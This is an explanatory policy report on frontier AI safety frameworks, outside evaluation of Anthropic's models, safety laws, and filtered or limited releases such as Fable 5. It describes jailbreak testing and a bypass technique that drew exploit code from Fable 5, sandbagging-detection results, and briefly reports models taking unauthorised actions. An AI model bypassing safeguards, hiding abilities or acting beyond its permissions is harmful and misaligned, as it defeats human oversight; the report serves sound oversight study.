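All these documents look thin by the standards of older industries. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to quantify the risk they would tolerate or to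 specify capabilities at which they would pause development. The scores cover what companies had written down by December 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite, and companies may do more or less than their frameworks state.

### Thresholds that change as models improve

Anthropic has also changed the thresholds themselves. On 26 May 2026, it rewrote the one for novel chemical and biological weapons, which had covered models that could "significantly help" with them. The threshold now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is currently the main barrier to developing such weapons.

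Anthropic defines the new threshold by imagining a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities. The model crosses the threshold if it lets that team design and deploy a weapon with consequences at least as bad as COVID-19, when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The baseline is a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

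The two wordings can lead to different conclusions about the same model. In Anthropic's rice disease exercise, graders thought the model had saved each team months of work. Most people would call saving that much time on a weapon significant help. But the model would count as a substitute for a specialist only if the team could not have finished without one, and an estimate of time saved can't show that.

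The new wording is easier to test in an experiment than "significantly help", which had a less natural cut-off. Researchers could give one team the model and another a specialist, set both teams the same harmless stand-in task, and compare the results. But the new threshold is also harder to reach, and Anthropic released Fable 5 the following month.

#### Automated research

The threshold for AI research has moved further. In version 2.2, a model reached the lower level if it could replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic thought it could rule this out as long as models could not do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of 12 hours, so this test was no longer useful. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that ruling it out with confidence was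 becoming harder and more subjective.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 set a much higher threshold, based on AI doubling the rate of progress. Readers couldn't tell whether this meant progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic specified that it meant capabilities. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress dramatically accelerates for reasons that plausibly include automation.

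Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years of progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, a doubled rate is 81-fold (9 × 9). The July revision clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools only offset a slowdown. For example, if chip shortages would have slowed growth to threefold a year but AI tools kept it at ninefold, the tools would have doubled the rate of progress (3 × 3 = 9). The threshold would still not be crossed, because the overall rate had stayed the same. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may just continue.

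Measuring this is defensible, but the threshold gives poor early warning because AI could be doing half the work of progress without crossing it. Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and have milder consequences. The former entry-level researcher threshold was one of this kind.

#### Learning or moving the goalposts

A company that never revised its thresholds would still be relying on its guesses from 2023. Anthropic found problems with three of its early rules, and keeping them would have taken effort without making anyone safer. It originally treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as grounds for stronger safeguards, then concluded that the level it had in mind did not require ASL-3. It had promised full tests every three months, but this left teams too busy running evaluations to improve them. It also specified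 a sixfold safety margin between tested models and dangerous ones, which nobody knew how to measure.

The suspicious reading of the same history starts with the timing:

| Date | Change | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The interval between full tests grows from three months to six | Anthropic had finished its latest round three days late |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Anthropic activated ASL-3 the same month |
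| February 2026 | The research threshold rises from an entry-level researcher to a doubled rate of progress | Anthropic was finding the old threshold hard to rule out |
| May 2026 | The novel-weapons threshold changes to "functionally substitute" | Anthropic released Fable 5 the next month |
| July 2026 | Faster research doesn't count unless overall progress accelerates | In August, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster |

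Timing alone is weak evidence, because Anthropic published five versions between late February and early July 2026, and models appear so often that almost any change would fall close to a release. The direction of the changes is more informative. Anthropic has also tightened its policy. For instance, it added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes in 2025 and gave the trust the power to request outside reviews in 2026. But these additions mostly concern procedures, or abilities that models were still far from having at the time, while the changes in the table relaxed rules that had begun to constrain the company.

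Honest learning could produce much the same pattern. People learn most about a threshold when a model gets near it, and a company that set its first thresholds cautiously would mostly find that they were too low. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some are persuasive. For example, it excluded insiders from ASL-3 because the threat it had in mind was large numbers of people misusing an unprotected model, which is more likely to happen because someone finds a way around the filters than because one employee steals the model.

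A developer could make the two explanations easier to tell apart by assessing each new model under both the old wording and the new. If the model falls short of both thresholds, the revision did not affect that release, but if it crosses only the old one, readers can see how much depends on the change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, explains both revised thresholds. However, the September outside review of Claude Mythos 5.1 supported only the conclusion that the model probably could not replace rare expertise. That leaves open whether it could "significantly help".

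A waiting period would help too. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the company can announce a change and rely on it immediately. If changes took effect only after, say, six months, a company could seldom use one to clear a model it was about to release.

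### The dispute over version 3.0

Critics of the rewrite focused on the dropped promise to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* describes the replacement as softer language about responsible development. That describes the main change fairly, although Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) includes an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

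The pause mattered because it was unconditional. A promise is most useful when keeping it puts the company at a disadvantage, and pausing does so mainly by letting rivals get ahead. A company that will pause only if its rivals are far behind or equally careful has excluded the case in which outsiders most need the promise.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, objects to the claim that competition left Anthropic no choice. In Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, he argues that the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic blames slow government action and a political climate that favours competitiveness, and notes that California, New York and the European Union now require companies to publish safety frameworks. Both accounts could be partly right, since companies had some influence over the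 politics but one company could not have produced a federal law by itself.

The best defence of version 3.0 is that the old promise had already lost much of its credibility. Nobody had defined the safeguards for the highest levels, and Anthropic doubted that it could build them alone. If Anthropic had left the promise in place until a model reached those levels, it might then have broken it or met it only by choosing a convenient definition. By changing the policy beforehand, it at least told people what to expect. Anthropic must also use the risk reports to describe risks that it could have left out of a simple statement of compliance. The reports have already had some effect, as when Anthropic disclosed in August that its biological filters had been off on contractors' platforms. GovAI's outside review of version 3.0 was mixed.

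Events in the autumn give both sides some support. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after its models took unauthorised actions. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). So the company has been willing to pause without the old promise. But its chief executive presented the steps it was taking as voluntary, and a company can end a voluntary pause at any time.

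In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing those steps, Amodei (2026) still calls a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wants development to go more slowly. Amodei proposes laws that would require risk assessments and audits, place outside evaluators inside companies, and limit how fast AI may improve itself. Such laws would address the competitive problem Anthropic gave as its reason for weakening the promise, because rivals would also have to slow down.

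*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a similar proposal, in which developers would have to show at each of a series of shared thresholds that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not specified where that threshold should be or what a company would have to do to pass it. Anthropic also left these details for later when it created ASL-4.

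## Outside review and legal requirements

Shared thresholds would work only if companies, governments and outside experts accepted the same evidence about a model. They already agree on much about testing in general. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers, officials and company employees from 13 countries met in Singapore to draw up common research priorities. Their consensus document lists contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei. The participants agreed that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and that no established method gives high confidence about the worst a model could do. They also agreed that outsiders can examine a model better with deeper access, and that companies have yet to adopt many of the existing secure ways to provide it.

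None of this shows how dangerous any particular model is. The drafters looked for points of broad consensus and left policy out, so the document doesn't record who dissented or advise a company that can't rule out a dangerous ability. People on both sides of a release decision can cite the same sentence, either to show that no model could ever meet such a standard or as a reason to wait.

A company's finding about a model can become shared knowledge only if outsiders have enough access to check it and companies use tests similar enough that their scores are comparable. The company also has to publish its evidence along with its conclusion. Reviewers need a way to record exactly where they disagree, because they may accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it, as METR did in May 2026.

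### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The model had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company based its argument mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey's problems in detail.

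The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who each thought the chance was 1% would have produced the same result as sixteen who each thought it was 45%. METR suggested adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people write in any number.

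Five of the 16 participants at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic asked those five what they had meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person had been "clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. It would have been accurate to report that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them only after the follow-up, and that one gave no direct answer. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and found no reason to suspect strong pressure. However, rechecking only the higher answers can catch overestimates but not underestimates.

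The wording may also have influenced people's answers. At the start of the survey, employees read that it was a main input to a decision about ASL-4, and one heading was about abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also doubts that people can judge how much AI affects their work. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

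Anthropic's reasoning also had flaws that a better survey would not have fixed. Anthropic argued that a model unable to automate AI research fully posed little risk of this kind. But progress could still speed up greatly if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. Anthropic also treated AI research capabilities as an early warning for other fields without arguing that they would come first. METR thinks they probably would, but wanted Anthropic to make the argument.

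METR rated each major claim separately:

| Anthropic's claim | Quality of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or weaker Anthropic models automating research is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
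| The same would hold if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |

METR would probably have disagreed with the main conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It was persuaded by its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and by months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. Much of this evidence came later. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and other data, which helped but weren't enough.

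Months of uneventful public use are fairly good evidence in this case that Opus 4.6 lacked the ability, since many people had the means and motive to try. But that evidence isn't available before a release, and if the model had had the ability, the harm would have occurred during those months. Anthropic turned out to be right about the risk, but the report had not given outsiders enough reason to believe it.

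The review was also slow compared with the pace of model releases. METR began on 6 March and sent Anthropic its finished text on 27 April. By then, Anthropic had given selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the review doesn't cover.

METR published two versions of its review, one assessing the report as Anthropic had written it and one assuming that Anthropic would make two promised corrections, including one to the miscounted answer. Readers can therefore see what the review changed and that the survey's main weaknesses remained. Anthropic could veto publication, which was a serious flaw in the arrangement. It didn't use the veto or remove anything, but readers can never see the reviews that a company has blocked. In an earlier pilot, METR also had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and it warned that the process would not withstand a developer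 that tried to game it.

### Conclusions that depend on a few experts

The September 2026 outside review of Claude Mythos 5.1 reached a similarly mixed verdict, though its reviewers had much less access and used only public evidence. They accepted Anthropic's finding on novel weapons but objected that it relied on so few experts, including only three for chemistry.

A panel that small can easily miss a minority view. Suppose one in five qualified chemists would have judged the model dangerous. A random panel of three would include none of them about 51% of the time, and a panel of ten about 11%. Adding experts would show how much they disagree, but it would not correct a blind spot they all shared.

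The reviewers also questioned an automated test in which the model had to design RNA sequences. People had two to three hours for the task, while the model had a million tokens and two hours of tool use. The reviewers estimated that people received two to ten times the resources the model did. The model had not saturated the test, so more resources might have raised its score. The reviewers asked Anthropic to show how the score changes with more computing, which would resolve the question with fairly little effort.

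The reviewers' strongest complaint was that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological evidence, although it had given outsiders a nearly final version of the model to assess other risks, such as autonomy. People who read only a company's own account can check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence described, but not whether the description is complete. The reviewers wanted an outsider to see all the private data, ask questions and publish a conclusion, as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had done for one of Anthropic's risk reports.

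### Reports that outsiders can compare

Even when companies report honestly, readers may be unable to tell whether two of them measured the same thing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a laboratory benchmark that OpenAI changed from multiple-choice to open-ended questions when it tested its o3 model. The change made the test harder and more realistic, but readers can't compare a score on the new version with published scores on the old one unless they know exactly what changed.

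McCaslin and colleagues worked with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society to develop STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Developers who follow it state which model version they tested, which safeguards were active, how they drew out the model's abilities and how uncertain the scores are. They also state which results would rule a capability in or out, what would prove their conclusion wrong, how much time staff had to interpret the results before deployment, and whether there were notable disagreements about the results. If details could help an attacker, the developer gives them to an independent body, which publishes a statement about them.

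A report could follow every item and still describe a bad test, because McCaslin and colleagues set out to improve only the reporting. Better reporting is still worthwhile because it can help readers see a test's weaknesses. In Anthropic's survey, for example, the weakness is obvious to a reader who knows that the lowest available answer was "below 50%".

Having one evaluator test several companies' models removes more of the differences. In early 2026, METR did this for the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. Shared software also helps, because scores can change a lot when only the test's software changes. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says at least one government unit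 uses Hawk, METR's freely available evaluation platform.

### Levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluators, which combine access to the model, information about it and time:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "black-box" | Ask questions and read answers and reasoning, including from versions that rarely refuse and with filters off | Basic facts about training data and internal tests, more about safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
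| 2, "grey-box" | Also train the model on chosen data and see the probability it gives each token | Also detailed testing methods and settings | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| 3, "white-box" | Also inspect and change the model's internal activity | Also full internal reports, transcripts and details of the training data | More than 20 business days | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

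More access mainly reduces the chance of missing an ability. An evaluator who sees only answers may have to ask a question thousands of times to learn how often a model gives one rare, dangerous reply. With access to the token probabilities, the evaluator can calculate how likely that reply is with far fewer queries. In the sandbagging contest, training a model on one correct answer, which Level 1 would not have allowed, revealed abilities that 160 hours of work without training had mostly failed to identify.

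Deeper access also creates risks for the company. An evaluator could leak a way around the filters, or use token probabilities to work out parts of the model's design. Charnock and colleagues think that technical controls and contracts can handle most of these risks, and that companies could already offer level 2. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried level 3 on a closed model, so its benefits for closed models are extrapolated from open models.

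The most obvious shortfall was time. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, roughly a quarter of the 20 business days considered appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's code of practice. In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they can seldom build a new one or repeat one that failed. If the period is longer, however, the company may keep changing the model while outsiders test an older version.

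#### What government institutes test

Government institutes face many of the same limits. The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, now called CAISI, jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. The tests covered hacking, biology, and software and AI development. The institutes also try to defeat safeguards. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given the institutes several versions of their filters, along with details of how the filters work and where they were known to fail. This lets the institutes test the filters harder than an ordinary user could.

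Governments have expertise and classified knowledge that private evaluators lack, particularly about weapons. But AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a company that gives access voluntarily can also decide how much to give.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to going beyond all three levels by letting outside evaluators work inside the company much as employees do. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these evaluators can watch models during training, follow decisions about deployment and talk directly to staff. An evaluator with full access to a finished model could still miss a filter that was switched off on contractors' platforms, while one working inside the company is more likely to notice it.

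Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a team from METR had started work by 15 October. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up the veto it had held over the spring review. It can still require redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

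Within three weeks, the arrangement produced a significant finding and also showed its limits. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

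That difference matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on whether progress has doubled. In November, METR's staff mostly judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as the year before. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) also reports this finding. The finding alone doesn't show that a model has crossed the threshold, since real research includes many tasks that nobody can specify well.

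Readers can't check the finding themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders would most like to examine such ambiguous evidence, but for now they have to trust METR's reading of it.

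How far to trust METR as an outside reviewer is disputed. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. The detailed terms, which appeared a month after the essay, answer part of the objection by removing the veto, but they don't address the point about authority. Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, but bank examiners have legal powers and can't be dismissed by the bank.

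Expertise in AI is scarce, so some social overlap may be unavoidable for now. Using several evaluators would help more than demanding perfect independence from one, and Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture. But Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, which gives Accenture a financial stake in keeping the relationship. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

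Anthropic's own governance has so far added little outside scrutiny. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August risk report but had not, as thezvi points out.

### What the law requires

A law can require a company to test a model, to report the results, or to withhold a model that is too dangerous. Most current rules concern reporting.

| | Test | Report | Withhold |
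|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Yes | To the EU's AI Office | Yes, if the risk is unacceptable by criteria the company sets; the European Commission can also order a model's withdrawal |
| California's SB 53 | As the company's own published framework provides | To the public with each new model, and to the state after serious incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | As the company's own published framework provides | Much as in California, with a shorter deadline for incidents | No |
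| White House accord | Voluntary pledge to use outside auditors or evaluators | No legal duty | No legal duty |

The European rules are the strictest. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, but those that don't sign it must still meet the Act's requirements. Signatories assess a model before putting it on the European market and update the assessment as the model or its risks change. They may go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's requirements with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

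The code also calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word. Charnock and colleagues interpret this as requiring at least their level 1. A company that gave evaluators five days would clearly fall short of the 20 business days the code suggests, but one that gave them 20 days without letting them train the model might comply.

California's law, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a new or substantially changed frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t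 add up* calls the law relatively light-touch and notes that it took almost three years from the launch of ChatGPT to pass.

A company could satisfy much of this with weak evidence. A survey like Anthropic's would count as part of a risk assessment, and a developer that used no outside evaluators would only have to say so. The requirement that a company follow its own framework is stronger than it looks because it makes written promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

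New York came closer to requiring companies to withhold dangerous models. In June 2025, its legislature passed a bill that would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

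The only federal measure is the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to Anthropic, one of the signatories, the companies pledged to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's work with METR, SecureBio and Accenture appears to fit that pledge.

Such a voluntary pledge gives an auditor no legal power to stop a release. Johnson reports that Amodei has suggested new legislation could let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when a pause in training is warranted. Such a body would often have to rely on evidence like METR's, which people can interpret differently, and it would need access to the material companies now redact.

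## Models released with added safeguards or limited access

Outside reviews rarely finish before a model's release, so developers have mostly had to decide with incomplete evidence. They usually compromise by releasing the model with limits on what it will do or who can use it.

An early example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared people would use it for fake news and spam. OpenAI published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. This let researchers test the models. Readers surveyed by Cornell University found the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of a version half its size. The Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But the delay gave less protection than OpenAI's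 schedule suggests, because two researchers from Brown University had already published a recreation of the full model in August.

### Precautions against biological misuse in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its stricter ASL-3 protections without having established that the model needed them. According to the model's system card, in a trial that asked people to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, participants with the model scored 63% on average and those with only the internet scored 25%. The ratio is about 2.5, but each score had a margin of plus or minus 13 points, so the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. Anthropic concluded that it could not clearly rule out the need for ASL-3 protections, which it had been able to do for every earlier model.

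For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic added filters for a narrow set of weapons-related requests and more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released the same day, kept the ordinary protections.

OpenAI made a similar choice that July with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code for its users. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached its "High" threshold for biology, but it treated the model as High. One automated filter checked all traffic for biology topics, and a second examined whatever the first flagged. OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5 in August.

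Active Site's laboratory trial, which included Claude Opus 4, is the closest thing to a later check on these decisions, but it was too small to determine whether the precautions prevented anything. The precautions could be sensible even if they didn't, because few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a weapon, so the filters blocked few legitimate requests. Applying the filters everywhere was harder, and Anthropic's contractor platforms had a gap in coverage.

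### Claude Mythos Preview

By April 2026 the evidence of danger was much stronger, at least for hacking. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws that software makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

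These findings concern real software, so they don't depend on how closely a practice task resembles a real one. However, Anthropic chose which examples to publicise, and most of the details had to stay secret until the flaws were fixed.

Outside tests supported the general claim. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, doing so in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

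With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no staff defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model's score was still rising when it reached the 100-million-token limit.

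Mythos Preview at first failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves an attack on industrial equipment. The version that Anthropic gave its partners later completed it in three of ten attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. *The Deferral Trap* points out that Anthropic also published a 244-page system card for a model that the public could not use.

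#### How far ahead the model was

An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit for it. Anthropic claimed a leap in both skills, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence for each.

The evidence on exploits is good. Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. Some sceptics had thought the two models were about equal, based on results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview or on benchmarks that both models had nearly saturated.

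The gain in finding flaws is harder to measure. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but spending on finding them had also jumped. If an older model finds one serious flaw for every $1,000 of computing, raising the budget from $100,000 to $300,000 would triple the number found without any improvement in the model.

Results have varied between projects. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, a heavily audited piece of software that its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools. Only one was a real vulnerability, and its severity was low. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* calls it simply untrue that Mythos finds flaws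 better than other models do. The Firefox figures give some reason to doubt that claim, but only a comparison on the same code at the same cost would settle it.

Epoch thinks that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main improvement was in sorting them. Because it can often write a working exploit, it can check whether a suspected flaw is real, which saves people a lot of time.

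### The public release of Fable 5

On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Eighteen days later, it released one to the public. Anthropic later explained that, in the month before the launch, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave the Glasswing partners Mythos 5, without the hacking filters, and released Fable 5 to everyone else. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers checked each conversation. When they detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, they passed it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk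 requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). If that is right, Fable 5 adds danger in these areas mainly when a request gets past the classifiers.

Anthropic was least sure of its assessment in biology. Its *System Card* (2026) concludes that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It adds that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In one test, the model predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies. It did better than AI systems built for work on proteins, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. Anthropic responded by sending most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, including many that it knew were harmless.

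#### Testing the filters before launch

The release decision then depended on how hard the filters were to bypass. Testers mainly looked for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked tasks. An outside bug bounty found none in more than 1,000 hours. Another partner sent single harmful requests, some of them disguised with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. But AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

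A bounty that finds nothing gives only limited reassurance, because attackers can spend far more time than testers. Suppose skilled people need an average of 2,000 hours to find one universal jailbreak. A 1,000-hour bounty would find none about 61% of the time. After release, a thousand attackers who each spent ten hours would find about five in total.

Anthropic accepted that it probably could not prevent every universal jailbreak. It aimed to make them so slow and difficult to find that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. To help, it began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers who could previously avoid having it stored.

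### What happened after the launch

The first complaints were about a hidden safeguard. Anthropic had made Fable 5 less helpful to people building rival frontier models, without telling them when the limit applied. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After a backlash, the company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and agreed to make the limit visible, as Fortune (2026) reported the day after the launch. Those requests now went to Opus 4.8 too. The change also mattered for testing, because an outside evaluator who gets a low score from a secretly weakened model can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the safeguard lowered the score. Even after this change, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* described the filters as almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model.

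On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

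Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the work with other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. The technique had therefore given the researchers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. This is good evidence that their use of it added little risk, but weaker evidence about what a more determined attacker could have done with it.

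Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and users regained access the next day. Fortune reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

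The two sides had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough, because every developer's safeguards are vulnerable to some. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on four points:

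- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people can discover it

The Amazon technique would score low on at least the first of these. But Anthropic proposed the scale after reaching its own conclusion about this case, which is a reason to try the scale on other cases before relying on it.

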